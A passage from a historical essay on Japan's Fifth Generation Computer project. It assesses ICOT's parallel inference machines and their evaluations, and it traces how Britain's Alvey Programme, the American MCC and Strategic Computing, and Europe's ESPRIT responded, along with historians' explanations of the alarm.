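More than 500 people had used the server by January 1993, copying over 2,000 files. ICOT had released 100 programs by the end of 1994. By June 1998 it had counted about 19,000 accesses to program files, and it reported that the number was rising fast because of KLIC, the version of KL1 for ordinary computers. Access counts are a poor measure of how many people used the programs.

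### The parallel inference machine

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's prediction of economic power depended on a machine that worked and that other people needed. ICOT largely met the first condition. The plan had called for a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed between 100 million and a billion LIPS. ICOT built five models of its parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors and reached 156 million LIPS at its peak, and another reached 153 million with 256. The MITI committee called this the fastest inference in the world, about a hundred times the speed of a mainframe.

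That is within the target range but near the bottom. The committee compared the result only with the lower figure, and it counted more than a thousand processors by adding up all five models, although the plan had been for a thousand in one system.

Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) gave the best sense of how far ICOT had come. When Japan announced the project, the fastest Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS, and large parallel machines hardly existed. A figure of 100 million is 2,500 times higher. Warren warned that the two units were not quite equal, because an inference in KL1 is less powerful than one in Prolog. When several rules fit a question, a computer running Prolog tries one and goes back to try another if the first fails, while a computer running KL1 picks one and discards the rest. KL1's method makes the work much easier to divide among processors, but a programmer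 who needs a search has to write it himself.

Most of the gain came from using many processors at once. Peak speed divided by the number of processors was about 300,000 LIPS in the larger machine and 600,000 in the smaller one. Each processor was therefore only about 8 to 15 times as fast as the best Prolog system of a decade earlier, and allowing for the weaker unit would lower that ratio.

This helps explain why ordinary computers could catch up. Commercial chip makers brought out faster processors every year or two and spread the cost over huge sales, while ICOT was designing special hardware for a handful of research machines. Warren wrote that by 1992 the best general-purpose processors equalled or beat ICOT's single-processor workstations on the programs those workstations were designed to run. He thought that commercial parallel computers might come close to the big machine too, if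 someone moved ICOT's software to them.

The committee reported that a theorem-proving program on the machine ran more than 200 times faster with 256 processors than with one, and that it proved some results in algebra that had been open questions. A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times faster on 256 processors, about as fast as on a supercomputer, and took only three person-months to write. The machine also ran a legal reasoning system that combined statutes with past cases, and a program that played Go.

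These results are impressive because such problems are irregular and hard to divide among processors. But they do not show that a customer would have been better off with ICOT's machine. Warren made this point when he wrote that ICOT should compare its applications with the best conventional alternatives that took a similar effort to build.

The project dropped most of its more ambitious goals. The original plan included machines that could understand speech and pictures. According to the committee, researchers found that this required an enormous store of organised background knowledge, so from the middle of the project they concentrated on written language and ways of representing knowledge. They never built a complete system that could converse with its users. McCarthy's early worry about common sense was largely justified.

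The technology was also hard to adopt. Warren thought KL1 was too low-level for most programmers, who had to work out how to split a task among processors. He had hoped the system would do this automatically, which was one of the original attractions of logic programming. His own group was developing a language that did, and he wanted to collaborate with ICOT, so he was not a neutral judge of the alternatives. But Stevens, who had no such language to promote, was just as negative about the market. He answered "NO" when asked whether people would immediately switch from conventional systems because ICOT's were so much easier to use, and "NO" again when asked whether special hardware made knowledge-based programs faster than general-purpose hardware did. He gave an "ABSOLUTELY YES" only to the question of whether the project had made Japan more visible in computer science.

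The manufacturers were already reluctant to sell ICOT's designs, and these answers suggest that they had judged the market correctly. Demand was even lower abroad. Warren reported that MITI was anxious for official foreign partners if the work continued, but the British government would support such research only if half the money came from British industry, which was unlikely to want software that needed custom hardware. By 1992 Japan was having trouble giving the technology away and was far from having leverage over other countries' industries.

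### The verdicts of 1992 and 1993

ICOT invited foreign researchers to judge the project at a closed workshop in a Tokyo hotel on 3 June 1992, during its last international conference. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* names 21 overseas guests, seven of them from the United States. Ten of the guests gave ten-minute talks to an audience that included MITI officials and managers from the manufacturers.

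ICOT's guests had strong reasons to judge the project kindly. ICOT described them as researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and said it also wanted to thank them. Many worked on logic programming and had gained from ICOT's support for their field. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than their criticisms, which were harder to make in front of their hosts.

Most of them called the project a scientific success but were much more doubtful about its practical value. Warren judged it "a considerable success" but thought its fixed phases and deadlines had made it too rigid for basic research. Gallaire considered the scientific success beyond dispute but wrote that the benefits to society had fallen short of some people's expectations. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning who had visited ICOT in 1989, put the economic impact at "probably close to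 zero" in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), although he hoped it would be large in the long run. He thought the people who had once spoken of a technological war had overreacted, and were overreacting again by calling the project a failure.

The MITI committee judged the project most generously, concluding that it had met its original expectations and offered a model for future national projects. The committee was evaluating its own ministry's project, and its members came from the same small community of Japanese universities and laboratories. It is a good source for what ICOT built, and it was frank about the speech and image work, but its overall verdict deserves less trust.

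On 5 June, two days after the workshop, The New York Times published a report headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Watkins reproduces the text. The report called the project a bold effort "to seize the lead in computer technology" that was "fizzling to a close" after spending $400 million without producing technology that Japanese industry wanted. It said this was mainly because the computer industry had changed direction while the project had not. It quoted Fuchi as saying that critics had once found the project too reckless and now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals".

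The newspaper was right about the market but less fair about openness. It presented the offer of free software to "anyone who wanted it, even foreigners" as a sharp change from the attitude of 1982. Releasing the programs was new, but MITI had invited foreign participation from the start and offered access to patents three years earlier. The article was also partly about American politics. Americans were debating whether their government should help companies compete, and the newspaper used the project to warn that even MITI could choose the wrong technology. A project that had produced only good papers was bound to look like a failure when judged by whether it helped companies compete.

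Feigenbaum returned to Japan in March 1992 as chairman of an American panel that visited 19 sites. The National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency paid for the study, which Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1993) published as *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*. The panel had weaknesses as a judge of ICOT. Feigenbaum had raised the original alarm and had made his career in expert systems. The panel also sent its draft to the Japanese hosts for review, which helps catch errors but may have softened some criticism. Finally, it studied the use of knowledge-based systems across Japan, and ICOT was only one part of that subject.

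Feigenbaum was most impressed by what ordinary companies were doing. In a February 1994 talk about the study, reported by the Stanford University News Service, he said that Japanese firms had mastered expert systems and made them a normal part of their operations, without "endless analysis and discussion". His example was Sekisui, which estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. This was a much more modest benefit than he had predicted in 1983.

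## How the United States and Britain responded, and how historians explain it

Western governments and companies began responding within weeks of the Tokyo conference of October 1981, long before anyone could know what ICOT would build. Two detailed histories show the order of the main decisions. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a London School of Economics thesis, reconstructs the British response from interviews with 61 people, including industrialists, civil servants and academics. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) does the same for the US Defense Department's programme.

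| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 1981 | The British computer maker ICL announces an agreement with Fujitsu |
| 19–22 October 1981 | A British team attends the Tokyo conference |
| January 1982 | A British workshop proposes a £250 million research programme |
| April 1982 | The Alvey committee starts work in London, and ICOT opens in Tokyo |
| May 1982 | The final proposal for ESPRIT, a European research programme, goes to the European Economic Community's Council |
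| September 1982 | The Alvey committee reports, and a US defence official drafts the first plan for Strategic Computing |
| Late 1982 | American companies found the research consortium MCC |
| April 1983 | The British government accepts most of the Alvey report |
| By August 1983 | *The Fifth Generation* is in print |
| October 1983 | The Defense Department's research agency issues its plan for Strategic Computing |
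| 1984 | Congress eases antitrust law for joint research |

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book therefore cannot have caused the Alvey report, the ESPRIT proposal, the founding of MCC or the first draft of Strategic Computing. At most it helped win support for programmes that others had already proposed.

### Why Britain did not join

In September 1981 MITI invited Britain's Department of Industry to send observers to the conference. The department sent a civil servant, a researcher from the banking industry, a defence scientist and three professors. Observers also came from fourteen other countries. According to Keliher, MITI did not invite foreign companies but was keen to recruit foreign academics, and presented the project as academic research for the good of mankind.

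Keliher wrote that many people in the West did not believe this and saw an industrial project meant to give Japanese companies world leadership. In Keliher's account, they took the invitation to academics as "a bare-faced attempt at intellectual exploitation" and a way to distract attention from Japan's unfair trade practices. This view is much closer to the domination story than anything the American reviewers wrote about sharing results. But Keliher cited no interview for this passage and wrote it six years later, so it is uncertain how many people held this view in 1981.

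ICL's position gave Britain a more practical reason to stay out. The government had just rescued the company from near collapse. The Centre for Computing History's *ICL and Fujitsu Merger File* shows that ICL announced its agreement with Fujitsu twelve days before the Tokyo conference opened. ICL could not afford to develop advanced mainframes alone, and working with Fujitsu let it sell a new British-made range from 1985, according to the Computer Conservation Society (2008). In a March 1982 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, ICL's chairman called the chip technology the company would get from Fujitsu the best in the world "bar none".

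So ICL, Britain's main computer maker, was already getting the Japanese technology it most needed through an ordinary commercial contract. The British team concluded from ICL's negotiations that cooperation with Japan would work only in narrow areas chosen by individual companies, and that Britain would do better to copy Japan's way of organising research than to join its project.

Participants in the January 1982 workshop agreed that Britain should coordinate its own research before considering collaboration with Japan, the European Community or anyone else. When a Liberal peer raised cooperation with Japan in April 1983, the minister Lord Trefgarne replied that the government had not ruled it out but did not envisage it "under the present proposals", according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

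Some officials distrusted even the ICL deal. In a minute that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists as *Visit to Japan, Hong Kong and Mauritius*, the Inland Revenue told a minister that there was "no question that Japanese interests come first". The minute was about the ICL deal, not ICOT, and British officials put British interests first too. By 1985 Britain had a formal restriction of the kind that critics feared from Japan, because anyone who wanted to exploit Alvey results outside the European Community needed a minister's permission.

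### What the Alvey Programme was for

The British programme began partly as an attempt to protect research funding. In September 1981, a month before the Tokyo conference, a board of the Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at one of its laboratories, decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme. Two AI researchers, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were already lobbying for a programme of their own.

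The Tokyo conference gave all of them a much better argument for funding. In November Clarke wrote to the Department of Industry to suggest a workshop. It took place over four days in January in Abingdon, near Oxford, and the whole Tokyo team attended. The participants proposed a £250 million programme centred on "intelligent knowledge based systems", a British name for AI. Keliher concluded that the original struggle for funds "was now subsumed into a UK response" to the Japanese project.

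Later that month the team reported to the heads of Britain's main computing and electronics companies at a London hotel. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, said he was delighted that no journalists were present, because everyone could be "absolutely frank". If British leaders privately believed in a Japanese plot, they could have said so there, but the passages Keliher quoted from a transcript of the recording are about how British companies could work together and who should pay.

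The companies then asked for a formal inquiry, and John Alvey of British Telecom chaired it. In July 1982 the junior minister John Butcher told the House of Commons that British support for fifth generation technology was "rather fragmentary" and that a committee was advising on what more to do (Hansard (1982)). According to the abstract of *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey (1983)), the government set up the committee "in response to the Japanese programme".

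Alvey's committee, which planned Britain's response to the Fifth Generation project, asked for £352 million over five years. The largest item was £90 million for advanced chips, a different technology from the one the Fifth Generation project was pursuing. The committee wanted £70 million for software engineering and only £26 million, or 7 per cent, for AI research. The industrialist who wrote the chip section told Keliher that he had reused a draft prepared for ESPRIT, a European programme.

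In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1984), the physicist Lord Flowers called the Alvey proposals "a direct response to the Japanese plans", but complained that they largely ignored declarative languages, the family that includes Prolog. Britain was ahead of Japan in these languages for the time being. The Alvey committee would hardly have neglected logic programming if it had thought this would give Japan power over other industries.

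The British also used Japan in arguments among themselves. One industrialist from a large company objected to the committee's consultations with small software firms. He told Keliher he had pointed out to his colleagues that the threat came from "bloody large Japanese companies" and that he knew of no small ones hurting Britain.

The government accepted the programme in April 1983. It offered £200 million, with £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million for university research and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence. Companies would pay half the cost of their own research, although the committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some projects. The official statement cited the "increasing threat of overseas competition" without naming Japan. Trefgarne named Japan only when peers asked questions, saying that Britain had to respond to a "major national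 initiative" by the Japanese.

Trefgarne had no reliable figures for Japan's spending beyond those in the Alvey report, though he was sure the spending was "fairly substantial". The government had taken about seven months to reply to the report, and the money would come from existing budgets. Ministers evidently took Japanese competition seriously, but they did not act as if they expected an economic takeover.

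Nicholas Ostler, a former official who had also worked at Fujitsu's laboratories in Tokyo, reviewed a memoir of the programme by its director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. His review, *The Alvey Programme* (1990), said that the programme had changed British research through public money and "panic talk", which he summed up as "The Japs are coming!" But he also thought the book showed that the programme was more than a panicked reaction to the Tokyo conference. One of the programme's evaluators, writing in Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), recalled that Japan's work on parallel computing had seemed a threat to British industry. Both accounts can be right, since the researchers who needed money may have believed the warnings that helped them get it.

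### MCC and Strategic Computing

In America, companies acted first. In late 1982, several computer and chip makers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), later based in Austin, Texas, to share the cost of long-term research. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, led it, but for many years it took no government money. It worked on chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and advanced computers, including AI. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, counted 13 member companies and quoted a 1983 report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that called MCC the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project.

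MCC is fairly good evidence that some executives believed at least part of the domination story. Many American and European companies saw the Japanese project as an attempt to take control of the market for high-end computers, and MCC's founders were risking their own money. But many of the early members were mainframe makers that were already struggling, so they had other reasons to share research costs. Garvey wrote that MCC followed "within months" of the 1983 book, but MCC was founded before the book came out.

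Competitors who did research together also risked breaking American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk, which made it easier for American companies to adopt a method that MITI had been using for decades.

Strategic Computing began at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-term military research. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought low budgets in the 1970s had left the university researchers it supported short of money. Roland and Shiman found that he used competition with Japan to justify the expense in his first proposal, in September 1982. Kahn wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on basic AI technology. Pointing to Japan's success in memory chips, he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

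Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years to match the Japanese project, on top of what DARPA was already spending. The annual budget would reach $225 million in 1988, about six times what ICOT spent in an average year, though Kahn could not have known how little Japan would spend.

Some of the alarm was sincere. Richard DeLauer, the senior Pentagon official who supervised DARPA, was "particularly exercised by the Japanese Fifth Generation", according to Roland and Shiman. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more of a salesman, linking Kahn's plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Influential members of Congress and their aides liked the idea but told him to bring a clear and hard-hitting proposal. The companies he consulted were less enthusiastic, perhaps because they preferred research that would produce results within three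 to five years.

By the time DARPA issued its plan, the argument had changed. The executive summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) did not mention Japan. It based its case on recent technical advances and military needs, and promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage an aircraft carrier's battle group. It estimated the cost at $600 million for the first five years. Journalists had already linked the plan to Japan, however. In June, Science News had run the headline *U.S. Challenges Japan in Planned 'New-Generation' Computers* (1983).

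Feigenbaum later said that his book had "definitely helped sell that project" by winning over congressional staff. This is plausible, because although Kahn had made his first proposal before the book appeared, DARPA still needed money from Congress. Feigenbaum may also have influenced the DARPA project earlier. According to Garvey, he used an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference to praise the Japanese project and call for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the threat.

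Many of the people Feigenbaum warned were close to DARPA. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves", meaning that AI researchers effectively controlled Kahn's office. Kahn could easily have heard the Japan argument through these connections, though they don't prove that he got it from Feigenbaum.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. Like ICOT, it produced useful technology but not the promised machine intelligence. One participant at a conference on the programme judged its success by its funding, saying "We've got the money," a remark Garvey quotes from Roland and Shiman's book.

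### What changed in Europe

Accounts of ESPRIT disagree about Japan's influence. Treleaven wrote that the European Commission set it up in response to the Tokyo conference. Keliher, citing a House of Lords report, wrote that it was not a response, because Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had conceived it in 1979. Garvey thought the large budget for Strategic Computing had inspired it, but this is hard to believe because ESPRIT's final proposal came four months before Kahn's first draft. Most likely, Davignon's plan already existed and the conference made governments more willing to pay for it.

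Treleaven is more convincing about how the conference changed European research. He said the government delegations came home believing that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Before the conference, companies and universities in Europe had little contact, even within the same country. Afterwards, joint research on technology not yet close to market became the normal way for governments to fund the field. Treleaven's own university, University College London, ended up working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

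Like ICOT's other evaluators, he had reason to be generous, and ESPRIT was already organising this kind of collaboration, so the conference was not solely responsible. But his account suggests that the delegates both feared Japan might win and admired it enough to want to learn how it worked.

### How historians explain the alarm

The historian Colin Garvey has gone furthest in rejecting the domination story. In a 2019 article in the Pacific Historical Review, he called the project "open, international, and oriented around public goods". He argued that American computer experts nevertheless portrayed it as an economic threat, and that policymakers in many countries believed them and funded their own AI projects.

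In an essay the year before, he explained why the experts did this. In the 1950s and 1960s, AI researchers had raised money by promising intelligent machines. When the machines did not arrive, DARPA cut the researchers' funding, and new promises no longer brought in money. Feigenbaum then found that he could raise money by warning that Japan would build intelligent machines first.

This fits much of the evidence from DARPA, but Garvey gives Feigenbaum too large a role. The British learned of the project directly from the Japanese, and their research council had its own budget problem. Kahn also had his own reasons to want more money. The same argument was useful to several groups, so it could spread without anyone coordinating it.

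Garvey also wrote that the project was free of "corporate profit motives". That fits the companies' refusal to pay, but it is too strong for the project as a whole, because the manufacturers had a say in running the institute. In October 1985 a delegation from ICOT's management committee visited Britain. Hansard (1985) lists its nine members, six of whom were from NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Matsushita and Mitsubishi. Their employers presumably wanted to know what the research might be worth to them.

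Evan Donahue, a researcher at the University of Tokyo's Tokyo College, stays closer to the older account. In *The Next Generation Computer*, he describes the project as a decade-long effort "to overtake the emerging United States computer industry". He offers this as background in a short project description and cites no evidence for it there. "Emerging" also seems inaccurate, since IBM had led the industry for decades.

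Donahue mainly argues that "AI" meant different things in the two countries, and that the Japanese wanted to integrate it more closely into society and the economy. American visitors looked for their own goals in ICOT's work and failed to see that the Japanese had different ones. This would help explain why so many Americans found the project a puzzling failure. It also weakens the idea of a simple race, though Japan could have hoped to overtake America by a different route.

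Roland and Shiman wrote about DARPA rather than ICOT, and they treat Japan as one of several pressures, along with the renewed Cold War, technical advances that seemed ready for use, and the Falklands War of 1982, which showed how vulnerable major powers were to "smart" weapons. DARPA commissioned their study but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to its records. Their study is still the best guide to the American programme because they could compare Kahn's early draft with what DARPA later told the public.

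### Recent retellings

The story about IBM still appears in popular accounts. A recent Tokyo Weekender article said that Japan's government wanted to "break IBM's global hold on thinking machines", though IBM's hold was on ordinary computers. But the article also includes figures that make the project look modest. The project's cost never exceeded 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research each year, and it produced 382 patents and 2,371 technical reports and memoranda.

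In their Diplomat article *Japan's long return to artificial intelligence*, Ma and Chan (2025) describe Japan as a former pioneer in AI. They see its renewed interest in the field as a search for economic resilience as much as for technological relevance.

Garvey has compared the 1980s with today's competition between the United States and China. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". He cited a Chinese government plan that, in his reading, openly aims at "world domination in AI by 2030" and combines civilian and military research. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, said that Japan's 1981 announcement started a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. "Arms race" is a reasonable name for the way governments outbid each other, but only the American and British programmes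 received military money.
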